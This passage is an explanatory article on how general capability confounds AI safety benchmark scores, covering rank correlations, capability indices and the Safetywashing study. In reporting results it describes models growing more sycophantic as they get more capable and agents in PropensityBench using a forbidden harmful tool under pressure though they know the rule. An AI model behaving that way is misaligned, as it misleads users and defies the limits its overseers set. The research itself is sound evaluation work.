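# Capability confounding in AI safety evaluations: separating safety-specific gains from general competence

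## What capability confounding is and which questions it affects

Capability confounding occurs when two AI models score differently on a safety test because one is more competent in general, and someone mistakes this for a difference in safety. Developers cite safety scores when they release a model, and researchers cite them when they propose a new way to make models safer. But models have become more competent every year, and that alone changes many of these scores.

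Birch and Cedar are two invented language models from the same developer, released in 2025 and 2026 respectively. Cedar is better at mathematics, coding and factual questions. It also scores 74 out of 100 on a safety test where Birch scored 60, and the developer announces a 14-point improvement in safety. The developer may have trained Cedar to refuse dangerous requests and to admit what it does not know. But if some of the test's questions are easier for a better-informed model, Cedar would have gained points even without any safety work. The two scores are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both. To learn more, an evaluator has to know how capable each model is and how capability affects scores on this test.

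### The basic terms

General capability is the competence a model shows across unrelated tasks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes it in terms of accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. A model that does well on chemistry questions, logic puzzles and Python exercises has more of it than a model that does well only on chemistry questions. Evaluators often summarize a model's general capability as a capability score, a single number calculated from several capability tests.

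A propensity is what a model tends to do when it is able to do several things. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. Working that out takes a little capability, but the model's choice then depends on its attitude to risk. A reckless model goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10. Being better at arithmetic never makes the choice worse, but being too cautious or not cautious enough does.

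Real tests seldom separate propensity from capability so clearly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that existing tests of propensity often mix the two, because the test situations vary in difficulty. This is a problem when measuring honesty, for example. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, covers lapses of honesty in which a model's output contradicts something the model has learned. Suppose one model gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one, and another gives the same wrong date despite having learned the right one. Only the second has a problem with honesty, but an evaluator who just counts wrong answers will give both models the same score.

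A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, meant to measure a property relevant to safety. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from a model. Evaluators usually arrange the scores so that higher means safer. For example, if the raw result is the share of attacks that succeeded, they report the share that failed.

A confounder is a third factor that is related to two others and makes one of them appear to cause the other. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more schooling, so age is the confounder. Similarly, the newer of two AI models has often had both more safety training and more of everything else, so comparing the models measures their combined effect.

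Two statistical tools come up constantly in this field. The simpler is the rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree. An evaluator lists the models from least to most capable, lists them again from least to most safe, and compares each model's two positions. In Spearman's version, the usual one, the formula when no models tie is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two positions. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety. The squared gaps add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical orders give +1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. Some researchers print the same figure as a percentage. Because the calculation uses positions only, it leaves out how many points separate one model from the next.

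A regression line brings the points back in. The evaluator plots each model with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, then finds the straight line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible in total. The line gives an expected safety score at each level of capability. If it is

safety = 30 + 0.5 × capability,

then a model with a capability score of 60 has an expected safety score of 60. A model at that level that actually scores 68 lies 8 points above the line, and those 8 points are its residual.

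### How capability gets into a safety score

Greater capability often raises a model's score on a safety evaluation. A model that has read more medicine is less likely to claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, so it does better on a truthfulness quiz. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that TruthfulQA scores rise with capability across the models it compared. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that an agent that understands the world better may also cause fewer unintended side effects, and that one able to plan further ahead may be more careful about steps it cannot undo. These benefits are real, but it is a mistake to credit them to safety work. On their account, truthfulness can improve through accuracy, honesty, or calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of these, accuracy is clearly a general capability,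 and a single truthfulness score does not show which one has changed.

On other tests, greater capability lowers the safety score. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could help someone cause harm, and a model's safety score falls with each one it gets right. A model that has learned more science in general will answer more of them correctly, so its safety score drops even if its developer took as much care as before. This confounding can hide safety improvements. Suppose a developer removes enough hazardous knowledge from a model to raise its score by ten points, while a year of general progress lowers it by ten. The removal would appear to have failed because the score didn't change.

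The same gain in knowledge can make a model look safer on a truthfulness quiz and more dangerous on a misuse test. The average of the two may rise, fall or stay flat, depending on how many questions of each kind the evaluator included. A near-zero correlation between safety and capability could therefore mean that capability doesn't affect the test, or that it raises safety scores on some questions and lowers them on others.

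A lack of capability can also raise a safety score, especially for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating software. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that is asked to download a song and reaches a page demanding a paid subscription. A safe agent stops and asks the user, while a weak agent taps on something irrelevant. A test that checks only for harm still gives the weak agent a good score because no money leaves the account. Safety scores then fall as models improve, much as they do in tests of hazardous knowledge, but the scores mean something different. A model that knows no dangerous chemistry is a poorer source of it, whereas the weak agent's failure doesn't show whether it would make the payment if it could find the button.

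None of this makes safety a by-product of capability, since models with similar capability scores can differ widely in safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists reported scores for two Meta models of the same size. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Llama-3.1-70B scores 46.7% and Llama-3.3-70B scores 50.0%. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, their safety scores are 0.78 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that knowledge of science doesn't explain.

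### Three questions that one score has to answer

Wang and colleagues start from a developer who picks a model for an agent by comparing safety scores, and they take from the theory of testing the principle that a score is valid or invalid for a particular use. The same number can serve one purpose well and another badly. With safety scores, people commonly have one of these questions in mind, and often do not say which:

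1. How safe is this model in use?
2. What did this safety method add?
3. Is safety improving faster than capability alone would predict?

The table adds two models to the invented pair. Ash is an older model from the same developer. Birch-S is Birch after the developer applied a new safety method to it. The developer did not use that method on Cedar.

| Model | Year | New safety method | Capability score | Safety score | Expected safety score | Residual |
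|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2024 | no | 40 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Birch | 2025 | no | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Birch-S | 2025 | yes | 60 | 68 | 60 | +8 |
| Cedar | 2026 | no | 90 | 74 | 75 | −1 |

The expected scores come from the line given earlier, 30 plus half the capability score, which passes through Ash and Birch. Two models are far too few to fit a line in practice, but this example assumes that the line is correct and holds up to Cedar's capability score.

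**How safe is this model in use?** Cedar is the safest of the four, and its score of 74 needs no correction for capability. Suppose a hospital is choosing a model to answer patients' questions, and the test resembles that work. If Cedar avoids a harmful answer because it knows more medicine, the patient is as well protected as if Cedar had been trained to be careful. Subtracting capability would mislead the hospital, because Cedar has the lowest residual in the table and would rank last, behind Ash, which does far worse on the test.

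Regulators, too, mostly ask whether a model is safe to use. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models commit to determining whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before putting it on the market. The experts who led the drafting explain that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. Capability is therefore a reason for closer scrutiny. Developers get no allowance for it, so a model that is much safer than its capability would predict could still be too dangerous to release.

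Even for this purpose, the raw score covers only the harms in the test, so Cedar could lead on truthfulness and still be the worst of the four on misuse. And if a model scores well because it is unable to do harm, it is harmless for now, but Tang and colleagues warn that this may change as soon as the model gets better at taking actions.

**What did this safety method add?** The method added 8 points, the difference between Birch and Birch-S. Both models have a capability score of 60, so the comparison already controls for capability and doesn't require the line. These 8 points are the safety-specific gain, the part of the improvement that a change in general capability does not account for. A developer without such a pair can overestimate this gain. If the developer had instead compared Birch-S with Ash, its previous release, it would have found a gain of 18 points and credited the method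 with 10 that came from general progress.

Even a before-and-after comparison can mislead, because a safety method may itself make the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a researcher who starts with model A and may end up with either model B, which scores higher on safety at the same capability, or model C, which scores higher on both. They call the extra capability in model C a capabilities externality. Their main example is training on human preferences. People prefer smart answers, so this training may partly teach the model to be smarter. They recommend that anyone proposing a safety method also measure its effect on general capability.

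A fair objection is that a method that makes a model more truthful by making it smarter has still made it more truthful, and the user gets the whole benefit. In strict statistical terms, capability is then a step between the method and the score, not a confounder. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the rest of the field is advancing capability anyway, so safety research ought to improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. They add that greater intelligence has mixed effects, since it also makes a model easier to use for malicious ends. This is a strong argument about where safety researchers should put their effort, but a weaker one about how to describe what a method did. For that purpose, it is sensible to report both the total gain and the safety-specific gain.

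**Is safety improving faster than capability alone would predict?** From Birch to Cedar, it is not. Cedar gained 14 points, and the line predicts a gain of 15 for that increase in capability. The developer's announcement was accurate about what users will experience, but wrong if it meant that the company had got better at making models safe. This answer is compatible with the other two, that Cedar is the safest model to use and that the new method works.

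This last question is the hardest to answer well. The models being compared differ in capability by design, so the evaluator can't use a matched pair and has to estimate what safety score to expect at a given capability. That estimate depends on which models are used to fit the line relating safety scores to capability. Developers give almost every commercial model some safety training before release, so a line fitted to such models includes the effect of the usual safety training as well as the effect of capability.

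### Differential safety progress and safetywashing

The last question is about what Ren and colleagues call differential safety progress, which they define as technical improvement that benefits a system's safety properties disproportionately, relative to its other properties. The idea goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival in which Bostrom proposed "differential technological development": holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom's examples included vaccines, which societies would want to have before biological weapons spread. In the table, the step from Birch to Birch-S is differential safety progress, but the step from Birch to Cedar is not. A step can qualify even if capability also improves. If Cedar had scored 85, it would have been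 10 points above the line, and the developer could have claimed progress in both safety and capability.

Safetywashing means presenting a general capability improvement as a safety advance. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, modeling it on "greenwashing". It originally described people who make themselves or their projects look more helpful to AI safety than they are. Ren and colleagues later gave it the narrower sense that evaluators now use. They observed that the problem is less severe in computing generally, because engineers can easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. Safetywashing can be unintentional. The developer who announced Cedar's 14 points may have believed the claim, having looked at two safety scores but not at the capability scores beside them.

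## Correlating safety benchmarks with a capability score

The developer who announced Cedar's 14 points could have checked how closely scores on that safety test follow general capability across many models. Ren and colleagues did this for dozens of safety benchmarks in 2024. For each benchmark, they calculated a capabilities correlation, which is the rank correlation between a set of models' scores on the benchmark and their capability scores. If the correlation is high, a developer can expect to score better on the benchmark simply by building a more capable model.

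### Building the capability score

The calculation starts from a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. This one is invented:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 40 | 10 | 65 |
| Fir | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Hazel | 60 | 20 | 70 |
| Larch | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| Maple | 80 | 50 | 75 |

The common-sense scores are closer together than the others, so a five-point difference there is equivalent to a ten-point difference in mathematics. To make the columns comparable, the evaluator standardizes each score by subtracting the column's average and dividing by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Larch's 80 in common sense is 10 points above the average of 70, and the standard deviation is 7.07, so its standardized score is 1.41. Every column now has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the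 standard deviation) of 1.

The evaluator then combines the columns into one number per model by taking a weighted sum. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models' combined scores as widely as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. These weights are the first principal component. Here they are 0.62 for knowledge, 0.57 for mathematics and 0.54 for common sense. Knowledge gets the largest weight because it correlates most strongly with the other two columns.

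A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its standardized scores. For Larch, that is 0.62 × 0.71 + 0.57 × 0.71 + 0.54 × 1.41, or about 1.61. Ren and colleagues write the standardized table as a matrix B and the weights as a vector PC₁, so the score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

The three standardized columns have a total variance of 3, and the capability scores have a variance of 2.54, so one score per model captures 85% of the variation in the table. If the benchmarks had little in common, this share would be much lower and a single capability score would make less sense.

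The last step is to compare the capability scores with each safety benchmark:

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness | Attacks resisted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | −2.06 | 35 | 70 |
| Fir | −1.20 | 45 | 90 |
| Hazel | −0.40 | 42 | 50 |
| Larch | 1.61 | 55 | 80 |
| Maple | 2.06 | 60 | 60 |

The truthfulness order matches the capability order except that Fir and Hazel trade places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so Spearman's formula gives a capabilities correlation of 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For resistance to attacks, the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is −30%. On this evidence, a developer who announces a better truthfulness score may only have built a more capable model, while a better resistance score would need some other explanation.

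### The models and the yardsticks

Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which are trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. All had downloadable weights, and they ranged in size from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Falcon 180B. The capability score came from twelve benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), MedQA (medical exam questions), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and PIQA (physical common sense). The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to chat, it accounted for 78.3%.

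Among the chat models, Llama-3 8B had a higher capability score than Qwen-1.5 72B (1.10 against 0.76), although the Qwen model is nine times as large. Among the base models, Qwen-1.5 72B scored well above Llama-3 8B. Chat training evidently changed how well some models did on the tests used to compute the score, so the score is an imperfect guide to underlying competence.

As a cross-check, Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. Where developers had not published a figure, they estimated it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Compute doesn't depend on any benchmark,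 so if a safety benchmark correlates with both compute and the capability score, the way the score was constructed is unlikely to be the reason. The two measures agree closely, with a rank correlation of 96.5% among base models.

Ren and colleagues give two comparisons for judging whether a correlation is high. Math scores on the SAT and the ACT, American college entrance exams that test similar skills, have a correlation of 81.5%. The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks is 67.5% among chat models. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

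The 67.5% is not directly comparable to a capabilities correlation, because it compares one benchmark with another, while a capabilities correlation compares a benchmark with a composite of twelve. A composite smooths out the quirks of single tests, so correlations with it tend to be higher. The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the capability score at 83% on average, ranging from 61.5% for MATH, a set of competition problems, to 89.7% for MedQA. These figures are a little inflated, since each benchmark is part of the score. Even so, a safety benchmark with a capabilities correlation of 67.5% follows capability less closely than most capability tests do, and one above 80% follows it about as closely.

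### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with the capability score. The table shows some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
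|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
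| CrowS-Pairs | Not favoring stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people have circulated | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another AI model writes | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
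| WMDP, biosecurity | Not knowing hazardous biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The tests at the top reward knowing or working out the right answer. WMDP, at the bottom, penalizes correct answers, so its strongly negative correlation is unsurprising. The sycophancy result is more worrying because the more capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The base models showed the same pattern, with a correlation of −65.6%.

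Ren and colleagues class both ETHICS and the sycophancy test as machine ethics, but the two tests' correlations with capability are nearly opposite. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures moral knowledge, while the sycophancy test and MACHIAVELLI measure propensities. They also warn against relying on this distinction without calculating the correlation, because a propensity test could correlate with capability too.

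Whether a benchmark measures safety or general capability can depend as much on the details of the test as on its subject. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the correct response is that there isn't enough information. The other version includes the answer in the text, which makes it an ordinary reading comprehension test, and it has a capabilities correlation of 76.8%. BBQ's creators included this version only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had cited scores on it as safety results for its Gemma models.

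TruthfulQA's correlation with capability also varies with the test's format. When chat models wrote their own answers and a judge checked only whether these were true, the correlation dropped from 81.2% to 32.8%. A model can do well on that version by answering "I have no comment." When the score also included whether the answers were informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%. The correlation for calibration depends on the metric used. The two metrics Ren and colleagues tried gave correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% on the same questions.

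Tests of resistance to manipulation differ just as widely in their correlation with capability. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to ordinary language tasks. Its correlation was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the unaltered tasks, so the changes did not make the test less correlated with capability. Jailbreak tests, by contrast, had negative correlations. Tests of image-recognition models showed a similar split. Robustness on natural photographs that are hard to classify had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, but robustness on images that an attacker had altered pixel by pixel had a correlation of −41.8%.

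Ren and colleagues' results on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people can't easily check, are less damning than they make them sound. They tested QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use both to study oversight. Both behaved like capability benchmarks, and they concluded that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of making models more capable. But oversight experiments use these questions as hard tasks, and GPQA's creators wanted to learn how experts can get truthful information from an AI that knows more than they do. A suitable measure of success would be how much better the experts do with a new oversight method. Ren and colleagues instead correlated the models' own scores with a capability score, and the models' own scores don't show whether an oversight method works.

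### A near-zero correlation in newer models

All these figures are for models from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis, partly because some of the tests require probabilities that they could not calculate for those models. When they added GPT-4o separately, it was clearly more capable than every model in their set, and developers have since released far more capable models.

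*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested twelve models, most of them newer. An AI agent receives a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful, either of which is supposed to complete it. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and spell out the consequences of using it. The safe tool always returns an error, while up to twelve messages put increasing pressure on the agent, for example by bringing the deadline closer. The PropensityScore is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the harmful tool at any point. It ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.2%.

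Sehwag and colleagues compared these results with each model's rating on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, and found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10, calculated from the scores themselves instead of the ranks. They describe it as a correlation with safety in the text but with the PropensityScore in the chart's caption. These would have opposite signs, but the difference hardly matters when the correlation is this small.

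The test's design helps explain the weak link. The harmful tool needs no inputs, so even a fairly weak model can use it, and being more capable doesn't help a model avoid it. The test therefore mostly measures a model's tendency to use the tool, which does not vary consistently with model size. Llama 3.1 70B, at 55.4%, was safer than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, at 66.5%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was less safe than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 68.0%.

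This fits the finding that tests of behavior need not improve with capability, although Ren and colleagues' behavioral tests mostly had negative correlations rather than near-zero ones. Twelve models are too few to settle the difference. Sehwag and colleagues also use Arena ratings to measure capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had tested them as a safety benchmark.

### What to use as the capability score

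An evaluator can choose from at least four capability scores: a principal component, a composite index, training compute or a human-preference rating. The choice affects a rank correlation only if it changes the order of the models. In a forum discussion of the Safetywashing results, the coauthor who writes as adamk said that a plain average of standardized scores would probably have led to very similar conclusions. In the invented table above, that average ranks the models in the same order as the principal component.

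A principal component is easy to calculate, but it needs a score for every model on every benchmark, or an estimate where one is missing. The scores are also relative to the models in the table, so adding a new model changes every model's score. These limitations make it awkward for tracking progress over several years, as old benchmarks become too easy and new models aren't tested on them.

**A composite index** can deal with these gaps. The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as combining 41 benchmarks. Wherever the same models have taken several benchmarks, the index uses the overlap to work out which benchmarks are harder. Two models can then be placed on one scale even if they have few tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the index, compares this approach to item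 response theory, a method from educational testing. It rests on one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes (α). A model with a capability of 150 has an expected score of 59% on WeirdML, where α is 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports an uncertainty range for each model. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, and it excludes models with fewer than four informative scores.

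The index inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular tests, which makes their models look more capable than they are. It adds that some evidence suggests developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A highly specialized model can also score low despite being excellent in its own field.

**Training compute** doesn't depend on benchmarks, so developers can't inflate it by training models to do well on tests. But many developers keep it secret, and it doesn't reflect improvements in training methods, which can make a model more capable without increasing the compute used.

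**A human-preference rating**, such as Chatbot Arena's, is based on people's votes between two anonymous answers to the same question. It is available for many closed models. But voters may reward a pleasant tone as well as competence, and they may mark down a model for refusing a request. If so, the rating already includes some of what a safety test is meant to measure. Ren and colleagues' figure of 62.1% for this rating is level with that of the weakest of their twelve capability benchmarks.

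Whatever the method, an evaluator should check that the safety benchmark isn't also part of the capability score. Ren and colleagues, for example, examined GPQA as a safety benchmark and kept it out of their capability score. In Epoch AI's data, GPQA has the largest weight of any benchmark in the first principal component, so correlating it with the Epoch index would partly mean correlating it with itself.

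More fundamentally, one number may not be enough to summarize a model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all the weights shown for it are positive, so it looks like general capability. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant compared with components from random data. Its weights are positive on tests of computer use and office work and negative on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Its five highest-scoring models are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

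Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence on whether a single underlying ability raises performance on everything, or whether models have many separate abilities that rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The second explanation fits slightly better, because Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

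This matters for capability confounding whichever explanation is right. Suppose a Claude model and an OpenAI model have the same capability score, and an evaluator gives both a safety test for agents. The Claude model may be better at operating software than the score implies. If that skill raises or lowers its safety result, the evaluator could mistakenly credit or blame Anthropic's safety training. A capability score built from agent tasks would suit such a test better. Epoch AI already publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

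### The argument for working on what scale does not solve

Ren and colleagues wanted their correlations to guide research as well as expose misleading claims. adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarize the case on LessWrong. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. With the premises from the post and the paper laid out in order, the argument runs as follows:

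1. Computing power keeps becoming more available, and AI methods that make good use of it overtake methods that do not. This is Sutton's "bitter lesson."
2. More computing power produces more capable models.
3. If a benchmark captures a safety property well and its scores rise closely with capability, the property will probably improve as models become more capable.
4. If the scores do not rise with capability, the problem will probably persist, and if they fall, it will get worse.
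5. Safety researchers have limited time, money and computing power.

They conclude that safety researchers should focus on problems with low or negative correlations, such as jailbreaks, sycophancy and hazardous knowledge, and leave the rest to capabilities researchers. The post adds that safety work may get only a small share of computing power if AI systems start to improve AI very quickly, so researchers should not spend it on work that amounts to making models smarter.

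They also argue that researchers can't identify these problems by reasoning alone. For example, a very intelligent system might plausibly resist simple tricks, but attackers might just as plausibly become more capable too. The measured correlations support neither view in general, since they are high for some tests of resistance to manipulation and negative for others.

The field could instead keep the popular benchmarks and ask researchers to compare safety methods on the same model, as with Birch and Birch-S. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a rule would last. They note that early research on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work returned to metrics that did not. They prefer benchmarks that reward only safety, which would make the rule unnecessary.

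They want benchmarks with low correlations, but they also hope for training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability, which would make the correlations high. These aims are compatible because the first is for benchmarks and the second is for models. A high correlation makes a benchmark a poor measure of what safety researchers have contributed, but it is good news if it means that future models will be safer. *The Sweet Lesson*, a later forum post, similarly argues that solutions to AI safety should improve with more computing power.

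### A high correlation with a flat slope

In a comment on the post by adamk and colleagues, nostalgebraist asked how the correlation relates to the slope, meaning how many points a safety score gains as capability rises. The paper mentions slope in a diagram but doesn't define it in its methods. Nostalgebraist suggested reporting how much the safety scores vary across models, or using the slope alone, since a developer can advertise a capability gain as a safety gain only if the safety score rises noticeably.

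Suppose five models, from least to most capable, score 20, 20.5, 21, 21.5 and 22 out of 100 on a safety benchmark. The capabilities correlation is 100%, but the most capable model scores only two points higher than the least capable. If a new safety method adds 15 points, that gain is too large to mistake for the effect of general progress.

adamk agreed that the variation in scores was a more natural way to put the point. When scores barely change with capability, he or she wrote, a targeted safety method will usually stand out, though not always, and scores can also be flat for reasons unrelated to the quality of the benchmark.

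The objection weakens the argument about research priorities more than this exchange suggests. In the example, the problem barely improves from the weakest model to the strongest, and another capability gain of the same size would leave it almost unsolved. But a researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that scale is solving it. The third premise is therefore reliable only if the slope is also steep. TruthfulQA meets this condition, since Ren and colleagues report that its scores rise steeply with capability, and more steeply in chat models than in base models. For many of the other benchmarks, they report only the correlation.

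### Correlations depend on which models go in

Another commenter, shash42, argued that the correlations describe the history of AI more than they describe the benchmarks. The more capable models may also have had more safety training, which could by itself produce a positive correlation. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive too. Someone could also lower a correlation on purpose by choosing models with a lot of safety training.

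An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Three older models without refusal training resist 30%, 25% and 20% of attacks, in order of increasing capability. Three newer, more capable models with refusal training resist 80%, 75% and 70%, in the same order. Within each group, the more capable models resist fewer attacks, so the rank correlation between capability and resistance is −100%. Across all six models, the correlation is +54%, because the more capable group is also the one with refusal training.

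Ren and colleagues' results show that training can change the correlations. They write that their findings generally don't change much when they use base models instead of chat models, but the difference is large for jailbreaks. On human-written jailbreaks, the correlation is −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. This is probably because base models have not learned to refuse, so more capable ones are better at doing what the attacker asks. Chat training weakens this link, and some developers train their models to refuse more firmly than others.

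The same problem appears in later studies. Wang and colleagues saw the correlation between capability and agent safety shrink from −0.45 to −0.16 when they expanded their panel from 21 models to 40. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compares ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, the correlation between scores on a knowledge test and the rate of successful attacks was −0.47. Adjusting for each model's average and each language's average reduced it to −0.03. Almost all of the apparent link therefore came from differences between models and between languages, and hardly any from a model being safer in the languages it knew best.

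adamk accepted much of this criticism. The correlations are not evidence of a causal link, he or she replied, and they depend on the choice of models as well as on the choice of capability benchmarks. An earlier draft of the paper had put more emphasis on the "model class," the mix of training techniques behind a model, and adamk thought the method made most sense within a single class or even a single family of models. In adamk's view, the correlations are still a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist.

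That defense is reasonable, but it makes the argument more modest. A researcher who uses a correlation from today's models to choose a five-year project is assuming that developers will keep training models in much the same way. In a footnote to their post, adamk and colleagues acknowledge that correlations can also change with capability. TruthfulQA scores seemed to follow scale less closely among weaker models, and they think it reasonable to expect the same change for sycophancy. If they are right, sycophancy, which their method currently marks as a priority, would start to decrease as models become more capable.

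### Improving and being good enough

A safety property can improve with every generation of models and still not be good enough when it matters. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to 4% of its 1,000 users, and its more capable successor gives dangerous advice to 1% of its 100,000 users. The rate has fallen, but the number of people who receive dangerous advice has risen from 40 to 1,000. People also tend to give more capable systems more important work, so each remaining mistake may do more harm. A rank correlation can't show whether a property will become good enough in time, because it contains no information about how good any of the models are.

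*PropensityBench* adds to this concern. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models correctly answered "no" over 99% of the time on average. Yet under pressure they used the tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average. Testing only whether the models knew the rules would have made the problem look nearly solved.

Ren and colleagues can partly answer this, because their third premise applies only to a benchmark that captures the safety property well. A test of whether models can recite rules is a poor measure of whether they follow them. They make a similar point about alignment, which they describe as how well AI systems follow their operators' goals. If dangerous exceptions persist in more capable models, they write, then today's alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. A benchmark made up of those exceptions would presumably have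 a low correlation with capability, and their argument would then imply that researchers should work on it.

But this answer also limits what the correlations can show about entire fields of research. Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory, the practice of deriving research problems from abstract arguments about AI risk, is a counterproductive guide to safety research. Their evidence on alignment itself comes mainly from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure whether people or an AI judge like a model's answers. The high correlations are a good reason not to cite either benchmark as proof of progress on safety. They are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable model would follow its operators' goals when it had something to gain by ignoring them, because neither benchmark tests this.

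## Whether safety benchmarks measure anything in common

A high capabilities correlation is a reason to doubt that a benchmark measures safety, but a low one is not evidence that it does. If an evaluator scored each model by tossing a coin a hundred times, the scores would have almost no correlation with capability, and they would have nothing to do with safety either. A real benchmark with too few questions or an erratic scoring rule can produce scores that are nearly as random.

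Scores can also reflect the form of an answer instead of its content. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The study's instructions told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions ask for a two-step route, such as "west north." A model that followed the instructions and answered "west" lost the point, and 47 models scored zero on all 52 questions.

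Caution is harder to spot because it looks like safety. A model that refuses every request gets full marks on a test made up of harmful requests, even though it would also refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. Refusing takes little skill, so scores on such a test may hardly depend on capability.

A capability score alone can't rule out these explanations. An evaluator also has to check whether the benchmark agrees with other tests of the same property.

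### Traits and methods

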